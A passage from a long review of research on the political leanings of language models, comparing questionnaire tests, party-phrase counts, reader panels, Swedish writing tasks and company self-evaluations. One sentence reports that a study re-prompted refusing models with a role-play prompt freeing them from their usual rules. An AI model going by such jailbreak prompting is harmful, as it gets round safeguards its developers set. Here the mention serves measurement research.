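Here $n_i$ is the number of seats and $p_i$ is the party's position: −1 for the Left, −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Conservatives and 1 for the AfD. If a model matched these parties at 75%, 70%, 75%, 50% and 30%, its score would be (−75 − 35 + 0 + 25 + 30) / 300, or about 18% to the left.

The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left, those with 32 billion 14%, and those with 70 billion 22%. Llama 3 models were also about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. The scale orders the parties by the seating plan of the German parliament, which puts the Greens to the right of the Social Democrats and at the exact centre. The models typically agree closely with the Greens, and this doesn't count as left-wing. Exler and colleagues contrast the models with the real parliament, which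 they put at 37% to the right, although their formula gives about 21% for the actual seats. But as in Hartmann and colleagues' comparison with German voters, the method gives every party a share, so the models' figure and the parliament's don't measure the same thing.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* supports the finding on size with a different test. It gave seven open models the Political Compass test in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement, and the larger models were consistently more left-libertarian.

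Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found no such effect in a much larger group of 43 models. They took questions from American opinion surveys on four highly polarized topics: the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles which issues better. They asked each question ten times and classified the answers as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. If a model didn't answer, they tried again with a prompt that told it to play a character free of its usual rules. The score for a model is

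$$\frac{N_{\text{Dem}}-N_{\text{Rep}}}{N_{\text{Total}}}\times\left(1-\frac{H}{\log_2 3}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, so mixed answers bring the score closer to zero. A model that gives eight pro-Democrat answers and two neutral ones scores 0.44, not 0.8. For the 41 models with enough valid answers, scores ranged from −0.39 to 1.00 and averaged 0.23. Twelve models were slightly to the right of zero, 19 slightly to the left and ten clearly to the left.

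Size, release date and region had no statistically significant effect on which of these three groups a model fell into. This doesn't rule out the German result, because Peng and colleagues compared sizes across many families of models. Differences in the makers' text and training methods could hide an effect that shows up within the Llama family. They also knew the sizes of only 30 models, and a comparison of 30 models split into three groups could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, their two larger Gemma 2 models, from Google, scored almost the same, −0.37 with 9 billion parameters and −0.39 with 27 billion, so greater size doesn't always move a model to the left.

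### When only the language changes

Among the models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 moved the furthest between languages. It was 4.8 points further right and 4.2 points more authoritarian in French than in English. GPT-5.2 instead moved 1.7 points left in French, and Mistral Large became 2.0 points more libertarian, while Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. Switching from English to another language also reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis, although some of those pairs were nearly tied.

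GPT-3.5 scored close to the center in French, but its answers may have depended less on what the statements said. As with BERT in the earlier tests, a tendency to agree with every statement could produce such a score. GPT-3.5's answers were also less stable. When the researchers replaced the official French questionnaire with another translation, the correlation between its answers to the two versions was 0.83, compared with at least 0.93 for the other models.

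The shifts could also come from the official translations, which may not mean quite the same as the English. To check, Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated the statements into Spanish and French with DeepL. The new Spanish text differed from the official one on 55 of the 62 statements, but 12 of the 13 clearest shifts between languages remained. Rewording the statements in all three languages, by translating them into German and back, made more difference. It removed GPT-3.5's shift in Spanish, which had been 2.1 points to the right of its English result. Its French shift remained, at 2.6 points on the economic axis and 3.8 on the social one. Results on a second questionnaire, from IDRlabs, also varied by language, but the pattern of shifts was different.

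Earlier studies disagree about how much language matters. Helwe and colleagues (2025), as described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved the models about two and a half times as far as telling them they had a particular nationality. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found very few significant differences when they put 239 statements from voting-advice websites to models in five western European languages. They had started with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were robust enough. That may be why the results differ, since a model that answers a rephrased question differently will probably also answer a translated one differently. Barmettler's results also vary widely between models. A Mistral model was consistent across languages only 50% of the time, and GPT-5.4 98% of the time.

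### Do models reflect their makers?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures instead of giving them a questionnaire. They used plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to judge how the writer felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, where the model supported the language.

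The researchers also labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged each model's ratings for every tag. The main difference, between what they call progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, accounted for 55% of the variation. Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively favourably. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models gave much higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

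Language explains some of this, because the same model gave different ratings in different languages. It may also affect the comparison between regions, since not every model answered in all six languages. But Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country answering in the same language, which language can't explain. In English, Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive values more favourably than xAI's Grok did. In Chinese, the ratings from Alibaba's Qwen appeared more internationally minded than those from Wenxiaoyan, which Baidu aims at the domestic market.

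Those remaining differences could come from the text each company selected or from how it trained the model afterwards, and neither has to be a deliberate political choice. The German model Teuken comes closest to documented intent, because its developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. In French and Spanish, it stood out from all the others towards the progressive end. Chinese rules also require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which makes deliberate choices likely there. There is no comparable evidence for most of the other models. Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify causes because too little is known about how companies built the models.

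The study's title therefore overstates its findings. The researchers measured what the models wrote and how the same models rated it, not the creators' ideology. Some of the results also fit the claim poorly. In English, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, and few people would group the companies' politics that way. In Peng and colleagues' scores, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the most pro-Democrat models, at 0.80, while Google's Gemma 2 models were the two most pro-Republican. Refusals may have distorted some of those scores, but one company's views can hardly explain both results. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

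Exler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about makers, but their evidence is weak because the two models they compared are closely related. They found a difference of only 1.8 points between DeepSeek's R1, which is Chinese, and Simplescaling S1, which is American. S1 is a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 also comes from that model.

Later versions of Grok lean less to the left than other companies' models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average isn't distinguishable from zero. The result still shows that a model from a large American developer need not lean left.

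### Which differences have a known cause

Of these comparisons, the one between languages comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the model stays the same and the researchers decide what it reads. If its score changes by more than it does when they repeat the same test, the new version of the questionnaire caused the change. But they can't completely separate the effect of the language from that of the translation, or tell whether the model's training text or its later training made it respond differently.

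Comparing models from the same family and generation isolates the effect of size almost as well. Meta trained the different sizes of Llama 2 on the same collection of text. The training text for the larger Llama 3 model ran nine months later than the smaller one's, so size wasn't quite the only difference. The evidence supports the claim that larger Llama models give more left-wing answers to German policy questions, but some of the difference may come from their choosing "neutral" less often.

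Comparisons between generations and between makers can show that two models differ, but not why. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI changed the training text, the design, the later training and probably the size. Peng and colleagues suggest that how companies train their models to behave matters more than size or openness, but they didn't measure that training. They inferred this mainly because the factors they did measure explained so little.

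None of these comparisons extends back to BERT or GPT-2, so they can't explain why the early models were spread over all four quadrants of the Political Compass while most later ones are left-libertarian. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, both to the first question and when the user first pressed it to take one. It adapted its answers to both conservative and liberal users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservative ones. Grok 3 is a closed model and xAI has withdrawn it, so nobody can now ask it new questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore recommends asking models a wide range of questions every day or week and keeping the answers. Researchers can still run new tests on Llama 2 because it remains available to download.

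## Politics in the text that chat models write

In a 2024 study, Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing chat models to pick an option, and most of the replies they read then argued for both sides. Open-ended tests use free text like this, including policy proposals and speeches, so someone has to decide what makes a text left-wing.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have judged the politics of model replies in four ways, which can classify the same reply differently. Suppose a user asks whether the rich should pay more tax, and a model replies, "Yes. Tax increases on the wealthy would pay for schools and roads. Critics warn of slower growth, but there is little evidence of it." A count of party phrases would move this reply to the right, because Republicans in Congress use "tax increases" more than Democrats do. Most readers would call its viewpoint left-leaning. A rule that only checks whether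 both sides' arguments appear would class it as balanced. Coders who record its stance on the proposal would write "mostly in favour", and would need to know the parties' positions to tell whether that is left or right.

### Party phrases and policy proposals

Rozado combined several measures in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published in early 2025. He tested 20 chat models from 2023 and 2024, six base models, and two models with extra training on slanted text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. Each model wrote 30 policy proposals on each of 27 topics, and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures such as senators, judges and journalists. More than four fifths of each model's 5,160 texts were about people.

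To find typical party phrases, Rozado took remarks in Congress from 2010 to 2022 and scored every two-word phrase:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(r\,d'-d\,r')^2}{(r+d)(r+r')(d+d')(r'+d')}$$

Here $r$ and $d$ are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and $r'$ and $d'$ are their totals for all other phrases. Suppose each party's remarks contain a million two-word phrases. If Republicans said "death tax" 90 times and Democrats 10 times, the phrase scores 32 millionths. A phrase with counts of 900 and 700 scores about 13 millionths, and one with counts of 9 and 1 scores about 3. So the formula gives higher scores to phrases that are both common and used much more by one party than the other.

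Rozado discarded phrases that were rare in *The New York Times* and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring ones for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican one "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". He then compared how often each model used these phrases with how often each party did:

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{JSD}(\text{model},\text{Democrats})-\mathrm{JSD}(\text{model},\text{Republicans})$$

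The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. A negative score means that the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 chat models had negative scores, and the base models leaned the same way but much less.

As a check, Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets, which is good evidence that the method can order texts from left to right. It is less clear whether its zero point is in the right place, because LeftwingGPT strongly favoured Democratic phrases but RightwingGPT favoured Republican ones only slightly. Rozado suggests that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget" or "marine corps". In that case a neutral text would score as Democratic. The prompts could add to the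 problem, since "voting rights" was both a prompt topic and one of the Democratic phrases.

Rozado had GPT-4o-mini label each policy proposal as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. All the chat models wrote mostly left-leaning proposals. The labelling model could itself be politically biased, although it labelled most of RightwingGPT's proposals as right-leaning. A typical prompt asked how the United States could "refine its policies" on a topic, which may encourage ideas for new programmes more than the conservative answer that the government should do less. The chat models also wrote more positively about left-of-centre public figures than about right-of-centre ones.

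Rozado averaged these three measures with the results of three orientation tests to rank the chat models. A small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2B, had the least tilt, and xAI's Grok Beta had the second least. GPT-4o came 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last. He warns that a different combination of methods could produce a different order.

### What American readers perceive

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. They showed Americans the answers in pairs, without naming the models, and had them judge the slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were significantly slanted towards Democratic views.

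Harrison (2025) adds in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Readers' average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

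This nearly reverses Rozado's order for Google and xAI. Different model versions could explain the reversal, and so could the different tasks, because a slant can appear in different ways in an essay on the death penalty and a comment about a senator.

In an answer about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba wrote that abolition "promotes fairness" and left out deterrence and the victims' families, and readers rated it left-leaning. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, reports that readers rated a Gemini answer neutral and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-slanted. Hall also describes a new round of the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025. Grok had the strongest left slant in that round, and Gemini was the only major model that readers did not find noticeably left-leaning. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

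When the researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, readers, especially Republicans, saw less of a left slant. Harrison reports that the new answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Readers also trusted these answers more. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a more careful tone rather than different arguments. Separating the two effects would require comparing answers that differ only in their hedging or only in their arguments.

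Readers' approval also doesn't show that an answer is true. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. A panel might well find such an answer free of partisan slant even though it is a bad answer. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about competing values, such as whether the state should execute murderers, on which people can disagree even when they agree on the facts.

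### Which side's arguments appear

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put the same set of questions to six newer models and applied a simpler rule. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, marked phrases in each answer that supported a left-leaning or a right-leaning position, so an answer could be left-only, right-only or both. He used a system prompt (instructions that a model receives before the user's question) to tell the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level, to avoid the first person, and not to "give the essay a title".

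OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 80% of the questions and a right-only answer to just one. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the others: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini covered both sides in the remaining 93% and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory for its resources.

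Schaul also asked each question five times and had a language model classify the answers. Its classifications matched his 98% of the time, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. So neither chance nor one reporter's reading can explain much of the result. But these checks all used the same 30-word limit, and Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products that way. Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the findings.

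*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests how much the instructions mattered by repeating the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first under the original conditions and then with the restrictions removed in stages. The results under the original conditions were close to the *Post*'s.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
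|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication, no word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication, no system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Replication, no system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, but the rest of the system prompt affected GPT-5.5 even more. When the author removed the prompt's sentences one at a time, the one about the essay's title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The author suspects that the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side. If so, the readers' study has the same problem, because Schaul took the prompt from it and changed only the length.

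The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The published percentages fit 19 such questions, each asked five times. On the 11 excluded questions, GPT-5.5 must have given left-only answers about 65% of the time. Many of those answers may reflect a view that both parties share. For example, one excluded question is about conquering territory for resources, which few Republicans support, so rejecting it is hardly evidence of a left tilt.

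A leftward tilt remained, however, when the author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the 95 answers to the remaining questions more strictly. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, including many that mentioned both sides. They rated 67.4% left of centre overall, but only 10.5% solidly left. For Claude Opus 4.8, they found some preference for the left in 29.5% of answers and rated 15.8% centre-left and none further left.

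Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, produced these scores, so people from both parties need to check them. Still, the scores fit the invented answer about tax. When it has room, GPT-5.5 usually includes the right's arguments but tends to give them less weight than the left's. The *Post*'s rule can't detect that, and under its 30-word limit the same preference may have led to one side being left out entirely.

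### Positions on Swedish issues

A study of Sweden's September 2026 election seems to contradict the *Post*'s result for OpenAI. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks. The proposals included adopting the euro and taxing meat, and 97 of them came from Swedish websites that match voters with parties. The tasks, such as writing a policy brief, a speech, a tweet or a manifesto, came from IssueBench, a collection based on real users' requests. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version. The researchers sent every version to six models between July 30 and August 12, 2026, for a total of 148,302 requests.

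Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. In the neutral version, GPT wrote mainly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on each issue got that label. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 43 issues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31, Mistral Large on 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 11 and Grok 4.3 on 9. Grok wrote only in favour on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. None of the models wrote mainly against any proposal.

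To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues turned the labels into scores from 2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and averaged them for each issue. On a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position is therefore

$$\frac{2(11)+1(1)+0(25)-1(17)-2(20)}{74}=-0.46$$

The Social Democrats strongly opposed the proposal, at −2, so Grok's distance from them on this issue is 1.54. Averaged over the 97 issues with known party positions, the distances for three of the models are:

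| Party, from left to right | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats are the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties are small, and none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers summarized the result in a press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

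That summary needs caution because a model can score near the middle on this measure without being balanced on any issue. Each party's position on an issue is −2, −1, 1 or 2, never zero. A model that always wrote neutral text would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the fewest strong positions. Every distance in the table is also between 1 and 2. For GPT, which is neutral on most issues, the closest party may depend more on how strongly the parties stated their positions than on GPT's politics.

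Another difficulty is the wording of the requests. The English example of a neutral request asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites an argument in favour. This could be one reason no model wrote mainly against any proposal. Apart from Grok, the models averaged 0.83 in favour of a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the law that governs changes of legal gender. They also leaned towards prison sentences for children (0.63) and a public ban on burqas (0.54). Neither a left-wing nor a right-wing writer is likely to support all four. Models that tend to support whatever proposal they write about would end up between the parties, because some proposals come from the left and others from the right.

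Bruinsma and colleagues warn that "in favour" does not mean left, and that the choice and wording of the proposals affect the results. Pairing each proposal with its opposite, as Faulborn and colleagues did with their statements, would show how much these problems matter. People have also not finished checking the classifier's labels.

### Two results for GPT

The *Post* found that more than four in five of GPT-5.5's answers were one-sided. A few weeks later, the Swedish researchers found GPT mainly neutral on nearly three quarters of the issues they tested. The two tests differ in several ways, but only some of those differences could explain the gap.

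| Difference | *Washington Post*, June 2026 | Swedish study, July and August 2026 | Could it make GPT look more neutral in Sweden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers of up to 30 words | Writing tasks of up to 1,024 tokens | Yes, strongly |
| Questions | Include positions that few voters hold | Mostly from party-matching websites | Yes |
| Coding rule | "Both" if each side appears at all | "Neutral" if roughly balanced, descriptive or unclear | Partly |
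| Yardstick | American left and right | Swedish party positions | Not for the share of neutral text |
| Version | GPT-5.5 | A chat version dated May 5, 2026 | Possibly |

The task is the best-supported explanation. Removing the *Post*'s system prompt cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers from about 80% to 34%, with the model, country and coding rule unchanged. Also removing the fringe questions lowered the figure to 15.8%, and 81.1% of answers then included both sides. The Swedish websites choose issues that divide real parties, so their proposals probably resemble the questions that remained.

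The Swedish classifier is stricter than the *Post* about what counts as neutral in text like the invented answer about tax. The *Post* would count that answer as "both", but the Swedish classifier would label it "mostly in favour", so this difference can't explain GPT's neutrality. However, the Swedish neutral label also covers text that only describes or explains a proposal, which tasks such as "Explain X" and "Write a guide on X" often produce.

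How a model compares with political parties depends on the country. A model that supports publicly funded health care is on the left in the United States but close to the consensus in Sweden. The Swedish classifier, however, compared each text only with the proposal, so the parties' positions did not affect how often it chose "neutral". The language could have affected this, but nobody has tested it by giving GPT the *Post*'s questions in Swedish or the Swedish tasks in English.

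The effect of the model version is unknown. OpenAI updates its chat version without changing its name, so the Swedish researchers recorded the date. To test the effect directly, researchers could give one dated version both sets of questions, with and without the 30-word limit.

The results are also compatible because a model can include both sides in most of its answers and still favour the left's arguments, as GPT-5.5 did under the stricter scoring. The Swedish study would miss such a mild preference because its neutral label includes text that is only "roughly balanced".

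### Grok and Arya

Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Gab says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". The results for Grok and Arya show how much these intentions have changed what the models write.

The evidence from 2025 suggests very little effect on Grok, at least as readers saw it. But by 2026, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post*'s test, Schaul reports, though it gave left-only answers even more often than right-leaning ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. In Vetto's June 2026 test of neutrality over long conversations, Grok 4.3 did best of five models and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, so how these models rank depends on the kind of test.

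Grok's shift to the right seems to be concentrated in certain subjects. In the *Post*'s test, it gave a right-only answer on transgender rights, which The Decoder notes matches Musk's public position. The Swedish researchers tested the same version of Grok and found that some of its largest differences from other models were also on transgender rights.

| Swedish proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five models |
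|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the law on changing legal gender | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Four of these proposals are conservative, so a model that was more willing to support any proposal would also score higher on them. But that can't explain why Grok opposes a third legal gender, or why, across all 97 issues, it is further from the Left Party and the Greens than Claude is, and closer to the Sweden Democrats. Two studies in different languages have found the same version of Grok to be conservative on gender, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

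It does not show how xAI did it. The Decoder suspects a deliberate intervention on particular topics. In the Chalmers press release, Moa Johansson, a researcher on the Swedish study, connects Grok's texts with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. A system prompt, selected training examples and different instructions to raters could all have this effect. The Decoder also suggests that Grok's remaining left-leaning answers come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or on text that those chatbots wrote. xAI has not published enough to test either idea.

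Arya's result is more surprising because Gab openly aimed to make it conservative. Schaul reports that Arya responded with a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than with a right-leaning one. If Gab relies mainly on its own system prompt to make Arya conservative, the *Post*'s prompt may have weakened or replaced that prompt. The short format could also have hurt Arya as it did GPT-5.5, but nobody has repeated the test on Arya without that format.

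Developers can train a model to lean right. RightwingGPT, which had additional training on right-leaning text, wrote mostly right-leaning policy proposals in Rozado's test. Arya's answers therefore reflect the method Gab chose, not a limit on what training can do.

### What the companies measure

Three large developers have published their own aims and measurements. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and said that leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes Meta's goal of removing bias and reports that some experts saw the effort as an attempt to please the political right. Meta blamed the lean on the training data available on the internet, but Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke* notes that the company had not disclosed what data it used,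 so outsiders could not check this explanation.

Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for an earlier model, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. The drop could matter politically if the earlier model had refused one side's requests more often. But the overall rate doesn't show which requests a model refuses, or what it writes when it answers.

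OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". It tested its models with about 500 prompts, which covered 100 topics from five political angles. The prompts on border policy, for example, ranged from a question about "racist border militarization" to a complaint that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias that OpenAI had defined, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

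This last finding comes closest to indicating a political direction, because the report's overall score adds left and right slants together. A 30% reduction could mean less left-leaning text, less right-leaning text, or fewer opinions of any kind. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025) also notes that OpenAI didn't specify who wrote the test questions.

OpenAI's best-known estimate is that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most people use ChatGPT for things that have little to do with politics, such as recipes, code and homework. If one response in a thousand concerned a contested political issue, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of those. OpenAI would need to report the rate among political conversations before it could be compared with the results from the *Post*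 or the readers' study.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes training that rewards the model for answers that fit certain traits, including that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The company tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

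| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A high score means that a model helps both sides equally when each asks for help. It doesn't measure which side the model's answers favour when the user gives no direction, so a model could score 100% even if its answers favour higher taxes whenever a user asks for its view. The Swedish researchers also found that the six models usually followed directions. When told to argue against a proposal, the models did so at least 97% of the time, and when told to argue in favour, they did so between 83% and 93% of the time. Grok 4's high score for even-handedness is therefore compatible with the left slant that readers saw in Grok's answers to open questions in the same year.

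The setup may also have favoured some models. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which includes instructions to be balanced on political topics, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the results. Llama 4 refused 9% of Anthropic's requests, the most of any model, while Meta reported a rate of under 2%. Both figures could be right, because the two companies used different requests and refusal rates depend on who writes them.

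Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, and gives two reasons besides the conflict of interest. A model that learned a political slant in training may fail to detect the same slant in another text. And in his research with Westwood and Grimmer, language models' ratings of political bias often differed from those of American readers.

Anthropic also tried other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one of the responses sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement between two models shows that the grading is consistent, but not that it is politically neutral, because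 both could have the same political bias.

Anthropic also published its requests and grading instructions, so people from both parties could grade the same pairs of answers, which would be a better check. But Harrison reports that surveys as large as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's were too expensive to run regularly in 2025. The check would also need repeating for each release. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had replaced the flagship models that the *Post* and the Swedish researchers tested that summer.

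## How models reason about ideologies

A model can give a left-leaning answer without being able to reason about the ideas behind it. A model that disagrees that the rich are too highly taxed may not know what socialists and libertarians believe about taxation. Even if it does, it may fail to work out what either would think of a new kind of tax. Its reasons on tax may also be inconsistent with its reasons on policing or free speech. Word embeddings could show none of these abilities, and early text generators showed little of them. In one GPT-2 text, for example, a character introduced as a Republican votes for Hillary Clinton.

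### Sentient shapes and two theories of justice

Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested seven models on the conflicting theories of John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls argued that people choosing rules for society without knowing their own place in it would accept inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefited the worst off. Nozick started from individual rights and argued that any distribution is just, however unequal, if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on voluntarily.

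The prompt described a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. Shapes with fewer angles join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. The models had to explain what, according to Rawls or Nozick, would make this world just.

The researchers first checked whether four of the models knew the philosophers' writing. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and has a minimum of 1. The opening of the Declaration of Independence scored about 1.4, a famous passage from Rawls between 2 and 4, and one from Nozick between 3 and 14. A colleague's remark, which the models could not have seen, scored at least 140.

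They then graded the answers as they would grade students' essays.

| Model | Rawls: recall | Rawls: application | Nozick: recall | Nozick: application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
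| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only QwQ, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, received the third grade, which was for reflecting on the answer. On Rawls, QwQ compared the number of angles to a natural talent and first proposed compensating the shapes that have many. It then reconsidered ("But wait") and noted that Rawls permits inequalities that help the worst off, so a council of triangles and squares might be acceptable if its policies improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons.

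The weakest answers mixed up the two theories. Qwen2.5 credited Nozick with Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness", and the small Llama model credited him with a principle associated with Rawls. Both also misread the prompt and treated the shapes with few angles as the disadvantaged ones. The small Llama model still got full marks for applying Rawls, although it proposed giving priority to shapes that were already advantaged. The researchers graded the answers by their own judgment, and they acknowledge that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful.

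### A map of concepts or familiar phrasing

Asghari and Biały draw on the political theorist Michael Freeden, who describes an ideology as a network of concepts, some more central than others. They argue that the best answers suggest a model may contain something like such a network, because it had no ready-made answer to copy. In support, web searches for either philosopher's name together with geometric shapes found nothing relevant. They also cite an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal numbers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then named the Colosseum when asked what stood in front of the tower, so at least some of its facts were connected.

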